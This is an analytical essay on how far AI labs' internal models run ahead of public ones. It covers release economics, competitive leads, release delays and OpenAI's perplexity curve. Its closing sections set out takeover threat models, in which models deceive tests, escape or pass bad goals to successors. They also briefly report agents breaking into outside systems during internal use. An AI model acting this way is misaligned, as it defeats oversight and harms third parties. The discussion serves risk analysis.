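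A survey by METR (2026) suggests that even if models improved faster, a fixed release delay could produce a smaller gap in uplift, meaning how much AI multiplies the value of people's work. Participants estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027. If uplift grew at a steady percentage rate within each year, a six-month delay would have left insiders with about 1.24 times the uplift of outsiders in the first year, and would leave them with about 1.12 times in the second.

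The survey is weak evidence about AI research inside a lab. Its figures are self-reported, METR sees reasons to doubt their size, and the last one is a guess about the future. The participants also weren't forecasting what would happen if AI took over whole research projects, the assumption behind the enormous gaps in AI Futures' 2029 forecast. But that forecast is a guess too. A fixed delay may slow outsiders' work only slightly if uplift continues to depend on how quickly people can check and use what models produce, but it could leave them working many times more slowly than the labs if AI systems start to do the research without waiting for people.

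## How a developer's lead over its rivals changes the incentive to release

A lab that holds back its best model will lose few customers until a rival sells one just as good. A long lead therefore makes withholding less risky, but it also makes selling more attractive, because the lab can charge a high price for a model nobody else has. Forecasters disagree about which effect is stronger.

### Two forecasts that conflict

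In *AI 2027*, the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. It sells its best model when they have caught up with its previous one, but keeps new models for its own research when it is far enough ahead.

Alex Kantrowitz predicted almost the reverse in his July 2026 essay for Big Technology. He argued that a lab should sell access to its models if its lead is long, sell products if it is tied, and perhaps reserve its best model for building products if its lead is narrow. He put OpenAI and Anthropic in the narrow-lead group.

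Kantrowitz argued that it was no longer plausible for one or two labs to reach superhuman AI alone, because China was producing open-weight models and Google, Meta and SpaceX were, in his view, spending with little regard for profit. He thought there might be five, six or seven labs at the top. Access to their models would then lose value whatever the leaders did, so the leaders might as well use their lead to win customers for products. He also thought established software companies were vulnerable because they had ageing products and were slow to reorganise. He admitted that the whole scenario might seem unlikely.

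Kantrowitz wrote about the software business and left out AI research, while *AI 2027* is mostly about research. Much of the disagreement comes from this difference. Researchers who consider both are also split. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people in 2025. Twelve mentioned keeping a competitive advantage as a reason to withhold research-capable models, and 10 mentioned financial pressure as a reason to release them. One, a start-up founder, thought people overestimated the chance of secrecy because "holding a model back is expensive". Three doubted that a lab could keep its advantage even if it tried, since employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and rivals make the same discoveries.

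### When withholding pays

A small model shows what each side has to assume. Suppose a lab has a new model ready for sale and is deciding whether to hold it back for d months. Its lead, L, is the number of months until a rival sells an equally good model. Four amounts matter, all in dollars a month:

- v is the value of denying rivals the use of the model.
- c is the value of the chips that the hold frees for research.
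- r is the revenue the lab forgoes, after costs, by selling only its older models.
- m is the revenue and market share it loses once a rival sells an equally good model, including customers who never come back.

The net gain from the hold is:

(v + c − r) × min(d, L) − m × max(d − L, 0)

Here min(d, L) is the number of months the lab holds the model before a rival catches up, and max(d − L, 0) is the number of months it holds the model after that. Holding the model benefits the lab if the total is positive.

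The figures below are invented. Both v and r are higher when the lead is long, because a rival that is far behind would gain more from using the model, and customers with no alternative would pay more for it.

| | Long lead | Narrow lead | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months until a rival catches up (L) | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Value of denying rivals the model (v) | $1.0 billion | $0.5 billion | – |
| Value of freed chips (c) | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion | – |
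| Revenue forgone (r) | $2.0 billion | $0.5 billion | – |
| Loss after a rival catches up (m) | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Net gain from a two-month hold | −$1.6 billion | +$0.4 billion | −$6.0 billion |
| Net gain from a six-month hold | −$4.8 billion | −$11.6 billion | −$18.0 billion |

With these numbers, Kantrowitz is right. The lab should sell if it has a long lead, and it gains from withholding only if its lead is narrow and the delay is short.

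With the long lead, holding the model back becomes the better choice if v, the monthly value of keeping a research tool from rivals, rises above $1.8 billion. At $3 billion, the lab gains $7.2 billion from a six-month hold and $14.4 billion from a twelve-month hold. Holding is the outcome in *AI 2027*. The two forecasts can therefore assume the same lead but predict different decisions by the lab, because they use different values of v.

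To judge how large $1.8 billion is, suppose the lab has four rivals that each spend $1 billion a month on research, roughly Anthropic's monthly spending on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Suppose also that each extra dollar's worth of research the rivals get done costs the leader a dollar. Withholding the model would then be worthwhile only if access to it raised each rival's research output by at least 45%. In *AI 2027*, Agent-2 triples algorithmic progress while the latest Agent-1 doubles it, so switching from Agent-1 to Agent-2 would speed up a rival's algorithmic progress by 50%. That is barely above the 45% needed, even if algorithmic progress were all that research produced.

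Real models in late 2026 probably fell well short. METR's estimates imply that Anthropic's total use of AI made its progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. A rival that already has a good model would gain much less than that from access to a slightly better one.

A long hold is much harder to justify with a narrow lead. With a two-month lead, v would have to exceed $6.3 billion a month for a six-month hold to be profitable. In a tie, no value of v is high enough, because rivals already have a model as good as the one the lab is withholding. With any lead, the hold becomes more expensive from the month a rival catches up. The lead therefore sets a rough limit on how long a lab will withhold a model, and the speed-up in research determines whether it withholds the model at all.

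Customers might also be unable to leave because every rival's chips are fully in use. In that case, m would be small and a lab could withhold a model for much longer than its lead lasts. This is plausible, since Anthropic had more demand than it could serve for much of 2026. But OpenAI and Google both cut prices in November, which suggests they had room for more customers.

The model covers only withholding an AI system completely. A lab could instead release the system but block its use for AI research. If the blocks work well, this is better for the lab than withholding the system, whatever the size of its lead, because the lab keeps much of v and loses almost none of r.

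### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI tracks which public model has the highest score on its capabilities index. GPT-4 held the top position for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models led between February 2024 and June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and none led for more than 98 days.

These figures make the lead look less stable than it was, because the new top model often came from the company that already held the lead. Epoch AI's list of record-holders has nine models from June 2025 to June 2026, but the lead passed between companies only three times. Google took it from OpenAI in November 2025, OpenAI took it back 23 days later, and Anthropic took it in June 2026. OpenAI held the lead for the rest of that period.

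But OpenAI stayed ahead by releasing new models. Epoch AI's scores allow an estimate of how long it could have held back each one before a rival sold a model as good. The table counts a rival's model as equal once it scores within 0.3 points of OpenAI's.

| OpenAI model | Release | First equal model from a rival | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 8 weeks |
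| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, the same day | None |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | 12 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 7 weeks |

The company with the best record over that year had leads of zero to three months, compared with three to nine months in *AI 2027*. The scores are uncertain by several points, and a different index might give different dates. The table also covers only models on sale, but a lab deciding whether to withhold a model can't see what its rivals are about to release either. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average since coding agents became popular in 2025. A lab that withheld a model for six months would therefore risk being overtaken several times.

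The leading developers were still close in November 2026. In late October, Anthropic and OpenAI were a point apart on the index run by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was eight points behind Anthropic. Within weeks, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60, one point above Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points more than its predecessor and took second place, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports. Google's best score had risen by about ten points between October and November, so Fable's five-point lead over Carbon was not large.

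In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi points out that Fable 5.2 leads only at its most expensive setting. One setting lower, it ties with Astra at 62.

Ordinary users would rank the companies differently again. In late November, Arena, a site where people vote between answers from unnamed models, had three Google models on top, Fable 5.2 in seventh place and no OpenAI model in the top ten, according to the Chinese technology news site ITHome (2026). But only 26 points separated the first and tenth models, so people would prefer the first to the tenth about 54% of the time. The leading labs were therefore practically tied for many everyday uses, though one of them may have had a lead of a few months on the hardest tasks.

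By these numbers, the labs were closest to the narrow-lead and tied cases, where holding a model back for long is very expensive. That would change if automated research gave one lab a large lead. The leader could then hold a model back for longer, and the model would probably also be worth more as a research tool, so both conditions for withholding would be met at once. This is the strongest reason not to treat the competition of 2026 as proof that labs will always release their models.

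### How far behind the open models are

Even a lab that is far ahead of other American labs has to consider open-weight models. In early 2026, Epoch AI measured their average lag at four months, slightly longer than the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

Cloutier and colleagues find that open models are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. Open models took 8.5 months in the era of reasoning models and between 4.8 and 6 months in the current era of agents. They say that in each era a frontier lab jumps ahead with a new method and the others work out how to copy it.

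These results are compatible. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day, including the weeks just after a closed lab jumps ahead, while Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open models take to catch up after one jump. The average lag can therefore grow if closed labs jump ahead more often, even while open models catch up faster each time.

Both methods may make open models look better than they are. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. In October, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that private tests or hidden answers made up 60% of it, and the gap between the best closed and open models grew from 3 points to 12. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Fable 5 for daily work, although the open model Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests. A customer with difficult work would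 probably have to wait longer than four months for an open model that could replace a closed one.

Withholding a model might also lengthen a lab's lead over developers of open models, who learn partly by distilling closed models and can't distill one that isn't sold. One researcher told Field and colleagues that labs would keep their largest models internal for this reason and sell cheaper models distilled from them.

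### Developers who are behind

A trailing lab has little competitive reason to withhold a model, because its rivals already have better ones and each month of delay makes its own less valuable. The week Fable 5.2 took the lead, Meta released Muse Ember, a model for repetitive tasks that costs $0.10 per million input tokens, an eightieth of Fable's price. PYMNTS reports that it is meant to do routine work while a larger model does the planning. Baidu released a low-cost model and published its weights.

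Publishing weights is especially useful for a developer with few chips, because other companies can then serve the model. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, one of the companies serving such models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. Open release also hurts the leading developers by lowering the price they can charge for their older models.

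But trailing developers don't release the weights of all their models. Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models but sells its strongest, including Qwen4-Max, only through an API. When Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weight model in October, Moonshot had not yet released the model's weights. Developers seem to release less as they get closer to the leaders, so there could be fewer strong open models if the companies that make them caught up.

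A company's other income also affects its incentive to release. In late 2026, Google and Meta could best afford to withhold a model because they had advertising revenue, but they had less of a lead to protect than Anthropic and OpenAI, which needed the revenue from releasing their models.

In *AI 2027*, the trailing American companies realise they can't compete and push for regulation to slow the leader, but the president sides with the leader. Real companies that fall behind could ask for rules that make the leader share or release its models, which would help them more than a slowdown that also applied to them.

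### If the labs agreed to slow down

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed the essay. He wanted outside evaluators with employee-level access, shared safety standards and international coordination on the pace of progress. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* notes that the companies still kept releasing products in early October, and that critics called the informal agreement a cartel.

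An agreement between labs could narrow or widen the gap, depending on what they agreed to delay. If they slowed the development of new models, the gap would shrink, because they would make less progress during a release delay of the same length. They would also have less reason to fear that a customer was using their model to get ahead. If they agreed to hold back finished models while their own staff kept using them, the gap would grow.

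In the invented example, a lab tied with its rivals loses $18 billion if it alone holds its model for six months. If its rivals hold theirs too, customers have nowhere better to go and most of that loss disappears. But the labs would gain no advantage over one another, so they would need another reason to hold, such as safety. Each lab would also be tempted to sell first and take the others' customers. The others would notice a release immediately, so an agreement to hold is easier to police than a promise to train more slowly, which Amodei's evaluators could be used to check.

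An agreement among the American labs to hold back better models would also leave out the Chinese developers. In early 2026, the best open-weight models were 8 points behind the best closed ones. If American labs stopped selling better models and open-weight models kept gaining 15 points a year, the open models would catch up in a little over six months, though they might take longer without new American models to distil. After that, the American labs would lose customers by holding back models together, just as a single lab does when it holds back alone.

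## How far ahead internal models have been so far

Measuring a release delay requires the date a lab's staff began using a model and the date it went on sale, but labs usually publish only the second. OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 and, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6*, planned to widen it over several weeks. GPT-6.2 went on sale on 17 November and, according to Overfeed's *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), appeared the next day on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. Neither model has a well-documented date of first internal use, so nobody outside OpenAI can work out how long customers waited.

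### The dates that are known

Claude Mythos Preview has the best-documented start of internal use. Anthropic first deployed a version of it internally on 24 February 2026, according to AI Futures Notes. For most other models, the closest date available is the end of training or a public demonstration. The Indian Express lists the months in which Anthropic finished training the three unreleased models that METR studied (Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4). OpenAI demonstrated its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, months before it sold a version (The Decoder, *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*).

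| Model | Earliest known internal date | Public release | Delay | Source of the internal date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Second half of 2022 (inferred) | March 2023 | About 6 months | OpenAI's account of a six-month wait |
| o3 | December 2024 (demonstration) | April 2025 | About 4 months or more | The Decoder |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 (first use) | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 | 3.5 months | AI Futures Notes |
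| Model 2 | July 2026 (end of training) | None known by the end of November | At least 4 months | METR, in The Indian Express |
| Model 3 | August–September 2026 (end of training) | 9 November 2026, as Fable 5.2 | 6 to 14 weeks | METR, in The Indian Express |
| Model 4 | September–October 2026 (end of training) | None known by the end of November | At least 1 month | METR, in The Indian Express |
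| GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September 2026 (internal tests) | None, shelved | – | Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal |

Most of the delays are probably longer than the table shows. OpenAI's staff must have had access to o3 before the company demonstrated it, and Anthropic's staff have used snapshots of at least one model before its training ended.

The wait for public access to Mythos Preview has a clear start date, but its end date is debatable because Fable 5 is a closely related model rather than the same one. Customers also lost access to Fable 5 after three days because of the June export restrictions. If the wait ended when Fable 5 came back on 1 July, it lasted a little over four months.

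The delays for released models have shortened over time, from six months for GPT-4 to between 6 and 14 weeks for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence of a trend, because there are only four delays and their start dates mark different events. Counting only released models also biases the sample towards short delays. If Anthropic released Model 2 in March 2027, the delay would be about eight months, longer than GPT-4's. Still, nothing in these dates suggests that labs have been taking longer to release models as AI has done more of their research.

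The capability gap between internal and public models may not have shrunk, even though the delay before release has. At the pace of progress at the time, GPT-4's six-month delay amounted to about 4 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If Anthropic's models now improve at 1.9 times the later pace of 15 points a year, the 6 to 14 weeks before Fable 5.2 went on sale amounted to about 3 to 8 points.

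Mythos Preview's lead can be measured more directly. On Anthropic's version of the index, it scored 5.8 points above the trend line of the company's earlier models. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic sold to the public that spring, scored about 1 point above the same line. The gap of nearly 5 points equals about four months of progress at the old pace, close to the time customers waited for Fable 5.

### Which of Anthropic's unreleased models customers got

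Only Model 3 has known public counterparts, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2. Customers got a version of it four days after METR published its report, but that version was weaker for AI research than the one METR had assessed.

Model 2 can't be Opus 5.5 or Haiku 5.5, because Anthropic was already selling both when METR called Model 2 unreleased. Anthropic may have skipped releasing it because Model 3 was ready a month or two later and was better. In that case, Model 2 would never have a release date, but customers would have lost little by missing it. It is more useful to measure the gap up to the day customers could buy a model at least as good, which was probably 9 November.

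Model 4 is the best candidate for an internal model with a real lead over public ones. It is newer than anything Anthropic had put on sale by the end of November, and METR's estimate of a doubled pace refers to it. But it had finished training at most three months before then, which is within the normal range of delays before release. It could be one of the far more powerful models in Mills's report of 24 November, though there is no public evidence that it is.

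METR also learned of a much older model, which it calls Unreleased 2022. Anthropic built it before AI could do much research, and never released it under any name that METR could give. A lab can leave a model unreleased for reasons unrelated to automation, so a count of unreleased models is of little use without knowing what they were for.

### OpenAI's log-perplexity curve

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* a curve of the company's pretraining results from GPT-3.5 onwards, including a model that OpenAI had not released. Pachocki acknowledged that the curve gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but he published it because he wants labs to agree on common safety limits, which would need a shared measure.

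The curve tracks log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Suppose a model gives the first token a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.25. The logarithms are −0.69 and −1.39, so the log-perplexity is 1.04. Undoing the logarithm gives a perplexity of 2.8, the same as if the model had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0, but real text can continue in several ways.

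OpenAI's test text is a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table also includes a Microsoft model that OpenAI tested on the same data, as reported in HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱*. The last column converts each score into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

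| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's base model | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's loss curve barely moves between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception is GPT-4.5, a much larger model from early 2025 that scores about as well as GPT-5.5. The curve starts falling again with GPT-5.3, with a very large drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further drop to the next internal model. If GPT-5.2 was still near 0.91, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.15 in less than a year, almost twice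 the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

The published values put a rough upper limit of about 0.12 on the gap between GPT-6.2 and its successor. GPT-6.2 presumably predicts at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, whose base model scored about 0.82, and Pachocki treats the range from 0.68 to 0.70 as not yet reached. The gap is probably a good deal smaller, because GPT-6.2 came after most of the year's progress.

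Even a large distance on this curve wouldn't show that OpenAI was withholding anything, because the curve measures models at the end of pretraining, before they are ready to sell. A lab that released every model as fast as it could would always have a newer model on the curve than on the market.

The curve is better evidence about pace. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. This differs from METR's guess that AI accounts for most of the acceleration at Anthropic. If OpenAI is right, its internal models could have pulled further ahead of its public ones in 2026 without automation being the main cause.

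### Objections to the curve

The score is an average per token, and models use different tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens). Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their score. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, and the logarithms add up to 910 for both. If one tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens, the score is 0.91. If the other cuts it into 1,110, the score is 0.82. That difference of 0.09 is about the same as the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

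The same problem may affect comparisons between OpenAI's own models. The company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the curve doesn't correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to cut text into fewer tokens, which raises the score per token. Part of the flat stretch after GPT-4 could therefore be real progress hidden by the new tokenizer. A lab can fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead, and several OpenAI employees replied to Davidmanheim that an adjustment would be easy.

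The test set is small, as OpenAI admits. Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, while Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible. Pachocki concedes that how well older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general ability. If the snapshot contains code that OpenAI's models wrote, newer models might also predict it unusually well.

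A low score doesn't guarantee correct answers, as Google DeepMind researchers argue in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. No one knows the lowest score a model could reach on this text. Scores will improve more slowly as models approach that minimum, and Pachocki warns that small gains there could mean larger leaps in ability. A gap of 0.05 between an internal and a public model may therefore matter more in 2027 than it did in 2023.

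The most serious objection is that the curve leaves out everything a lab does after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. The acceleration described in Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, yet OpenAI's curve was almost flat for much of that time. In late 2024, the curve would have shown hardly any gap between an internal reasoning model and a public model, although reasoning was the biggest advance of the period.

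So the curve can show a lead in pretraining but can't rule out a lead in anything else. It is most useful for comparing successive models from the same lab with the same tokenizer, and OpenAI is the only lab that has published such a curve. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspects that METR's unredacted report on Anthropic contains equivalent scores, but he has no inside information.

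### When the research model is a worse product

The version of o3 that OpenAI demonstrated in December 2024 scored nearly 80% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. The version customers got the following April scored lower. The Information reported that OpenAI had to make major reductions to the model for the chat version, and OpenAI hadn't commented. Even when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, it scored 65.7%, and the best public model on the test, xAI's Grok 4, scored about 68%.

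On that benchmark, public models still scored below a preview that OpenAI had shown eight months earlier. But the preview cost far more per puzzle than its rivals, while GPT-5 cost 51 cents. For most customers, a slightly weaker model at that price is a better product. Comparing only top scores would show a long lead for the preview, although few people outside the lab would have paid for the extra capability.

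GPT-4.5 was one of the largest models OpenAI had built, and its log-perplexity was far ahead of its time, but customers were disappointed. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI then used less pretraining compute for GPT-5. If OpenAI had kept GPT-4.5 internal, outsiders who knew only its size and log-perplexity might have thought the company had a large secret lead.

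A lab's researchers can put up with a model's flaws more easily than customers can, because they know its quirks and can save a slow, expensive model for the few problems where it helps. An internal model can therefore speed up research even if it would be a poor product, so outsiders need to know what staff use it for to judge how much of an advantage it gives.

### The results that labs choose to announce

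Most of what the public knows about internal models comes from the companies that built them, and they choose what to announce. OpenAI and Anthropic have publicised mathematical results from unreleased models. These results are good evidence of ability in mathematics, but companies are unlikely to publicise the fields where a new model is no better than the old one.

A lab that tests a model in enough fields will find something to announce. If an internal model is no better overall than the public one, but has an independent 50% chance of beating it in each of ten fields, it has a 99.9% chance of winning in at least one. Real announcements are more impressive than that, since a proof of an old conjecture isn't luck, but a single spectacular result still doesn't show how large the general gap is.

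OpenAI's use of the ARC benchmark is an example of selective reporting. According to The Decoder, OpenAI featured the benchmark in earlier launches but didn't mention it when presenting GPT-5, which had scored below both Grok 4 and the old o3 preview.

Secrecy biases the record in the opposite direction. A lab that feared attention would not disclose that it was using a much stronger model, so its best internal work would be missing from the public list. METR's three models became public knowledge because Anthropic gave METR access, and there is no comparable account of Google's or xAI's models. The table of release delays has the same weakness, since people looked up when Mythos Preview was first used partly because Anthropic was holding it back. A model that went on sale two weeks after staff got it would not have attracted that interest.

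### AI 2027 compared with events

*AI 2027* is the most specific forecast of when internal models would pull ahead of public ones. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, starts withholding models from the public in January 2027, so the scenario's central prediction was still untested at the end of November 2026. The table shows the comparisons that are possible so far.

| | *AI 2027* | Events up to November 2026 |
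|---|---|---|
| First strong model withheld from the public | Agent-2, January 2027 | Mythos Preview, from February 2026 |
| Wait for a related public model | 4 months, from Agent-3 to Agent-3-mini | 3.5 months, from Mythos Preview to Fable 5 |
| Overall pace of progress | About 2× in January 2027 | About 2× at Anthropic in October 2026 (METR) |
| The leader's advantage over rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 3 months for OpenAI's public models |
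| Who knows of the best model | Staff, a few dozen officials and Chinese spies | The public knows that stronger models exist, but few details |

Anthropic held back a strong model almost a year earlier than OpenBrain does in the scenario. But Anthropic did so openly and then sold a closely related model widely, while OpenBrain hides what Agent-2 can do and sells nothing based on it. Both companies later released a model to the public after a wait of about four months, but Agent-3-mini is weaker than Agent-3, while Fable 5 is a full-size model with some uses blocked.

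In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz interprets METR's finding as several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The lead is smaller if only the speed-up from AI is counted. METR's figures imply that AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. If algorithms account for half of normal progress, as *AI 2027* assumes, AI was making algorithmic progress about 2.4 times as fast in October. In the scenario, that figure is 2 for the last version of Agent-1 and 3 for Agent-2 three months later. Anthropic was therefore roughly on the scenario's schedule or slightly ahead, though the uncertainty is much larger than the difference. Naam's data on OpenAI's internal work suggest slower progress.

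The scenario's largest gaps come later. According to AI Futures Notes, the scenario has Agent-4 fully automating research in late 2027 and building Agent-5, a superintelligence. By December, the company and the government defer to Agent-5, while public models are months behind. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's data also makes near-full automation plausible by then.

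## Whether a wider gap would be harmful, and the rules that bear on it

In *AI 2027*, the gap between internal and public models is part of what goes wrong. Only the leading company and a few senior officials see AI research speeding up. Everyone else judges the danger by public models that are months behind, so nobody acts in time. But people who worry about AI disagree about whether a wider gap is harmful in general. Many of them want labs to hold powerful models back until they can show the models are safe, which widens the gap if lab staff keep using the models in the meantime.

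### Where the danger begins

In June 2026, AI Futures Notes argued that labs shouldn't delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use. The essay is about two kinds of takeover. In one, an AI system seizes control to pursue goals that no person has. In the other, it seizes control on behalf of one person or a small group. The author describes the path to either as a loop:

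1. A lab starts using a new model internally. The model can do AI research by itself, but the public can't use it.
2. The model helps to build a more capable successor.
3. The lab releases the successor. If the successor wants to take over and is able to, it does. Otherwise the lab puts it to work on research, and the loop starts again.

The catastrophe happens at release, but testing each model before release and holding back any that fail would probably come too late if the lab had handed its research to a model with the wrong goals several generations earlier. The author argues that a successor's goals depend on the model that built it.

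The author thinks a lab's plan never to release a model capable of a takeover is very unlikely to work. Such a model might appear safe in tests or outmanoeuvre the people trying to block its release. Competition and the model's usefulness would also push the lab to release it. Even if the lab resisted, the model might escape, or a thief might steal and release it.

This argument assumes that a model passes its goals to the model it builds. The essay gives a scenario for this but no experiment. People still directed the research at Anthropic in October 2026, so they had chances to notice and correct a successor's goals. The argument becomes stronger as labs approach full automation. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems while OpenAI was running them internally, which supports the narrower claim that danger can begin before release. One reader of the essay went further than its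 author and guessed that a takeover was much more likely to come from an internal model than from a released one.

Delay also has drawbacks, according to the essay. It gives society less time to understand what AI can do, and it keeps the strongest tools in few hands. Outsiders could use those tools for safety research, or to help people reason well and reach agreements. The author holds the conclusion tentatively and says it could easily change.

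### Power that outsiders cannot see

Stix and colleagues worry about what a company could do with a large internal lead, even if its models did as they were told. Outsiders have usually been able to follow AI progress through new data centres and large purchases of chips. Software improvements require neither, so a lab whose models improved its software could advance very quickly without any outward warning.

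They illustrate the speed with a calculation. Suppose better algorithms normally cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, and AI researchers make that a ninth. An ordinary year of progress would then take half a year, because 9^(1/2) = 3.

A company in this position could run as many copies of its AI workers as its chips allowed and might outcompete ordinary firms in almost any industry. Regulators work too slowly to keep up, and a trade union has little leverage over a company that barely needs human staff. Governments might come to depend on the company's systems for their most important operations, which would give it political power that nobody voted for. A few people could also seize power deliberately. A company executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted use of the newest model might need far fewer conspirators than a traditional coup does.

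No company was close to this in late 2026, and the evidence on whether outsiders would notice is mixed. METR found that the speed of Anthropic's overall progress had roughly doubled, about the speed-up in the calculation, and the public heard about it within weeks. But METR learned this only because Anthropic gave it access, and it judged that Anthropic's own public report had understated the acceleration. A secret speed-up would also be harder if automated research needs a lot of chips for experiments, as *AI 2027* assumes, though outsiders could see only the chips and not what the company was learning from them.

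Public release would reduce this danger by giving other people comparable tools and showing them what is possible. Some danger would remain, because an executive could still use a version without safeguards, or one with abilities that the lab had blocked for customers.

### Equal access for outside safety researchers

*Model access for third-parties* proposes the narrower remedy of giving outside safety researchers the same models as a lab's own staff. The proposal is meant for forecasters, grantmakers, academics, groups that test models, and people who build defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, but not for the public, governments or competing labs.

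The author thinks equal access might do more good than a tenfold increase in safety groups' staff, but that would require an uplift gap much larger than any that existed in 2026. In the first section's invented example, the uplift gap reaches 2, so equal access would help a safety group as much as doubling its staff.

One reply to the post adds that most good safety work will probably take place outside the leading lab when it matters most. A researcher who joins a lab today can't know which lab will be ahead, and a leading lab might restrict its best model to a small group of its own employees. The reply also distinguishes using a model for one's own work from studying it, which may require training it further or looking at its internal workings. Ordinary customer access doesn't allow this. OpenAI let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards before release, but this doesn't mean METR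 could use that version to speed up its own research.

The author expects that donors can pay for the computing power and thinks security is likely to be an obstacle, but found it hard to predict what labs would demand. Anthropic chose its first Mythos partners because they ran important infrastructure, and weeks later government restrictions made nationality the obstacle. The planned sequel's working title was "I can't think of good interventions for ensuring third-party model access".

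Equal access would spread the benefits of strong models without giving the models to attackers or rival labs. But it would leave legislators and the public as uninformed as before, and it would depend on the labs' goodwill. People who replied to the post disagreed about whether METR should say publicly what access it had. One feared that other groups would then pester the labs for the same access, while another thought it very bad if evaluators couldn't complain in public. METR has admitted that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions, which suggests that the second worry is justified.

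### What delay protects

The strongest reason to delay releasing a model is that attackers can't use it without access. AI Futures Notes accepts this for the near term but is more doubtful about delay over longer periods.

| Period | Effect of delay on catastrophic misuse, in the author's view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks to months | Good | Fewer people can misuse the first dangerous models |
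| About one to five years | Unclear | Gradual release shows people the risks and equips more defenders |
| Longer | Probably bad | The worst weapons may come from later superintelligence, so it matters more that society has adapted well |

The best policy also differs between biology and computer security. The author thinks attackers probably have a bigger advantage over defenders in biology than in computer security, but that a lab can refuse dangerous biology requests without hurting defenders much. In computer security, defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. This suggests blocking some biology requests instead of withholding the whole model, though Anthropic's filters had side effects in biology too, making Fable 5 unusable for professional biologists.

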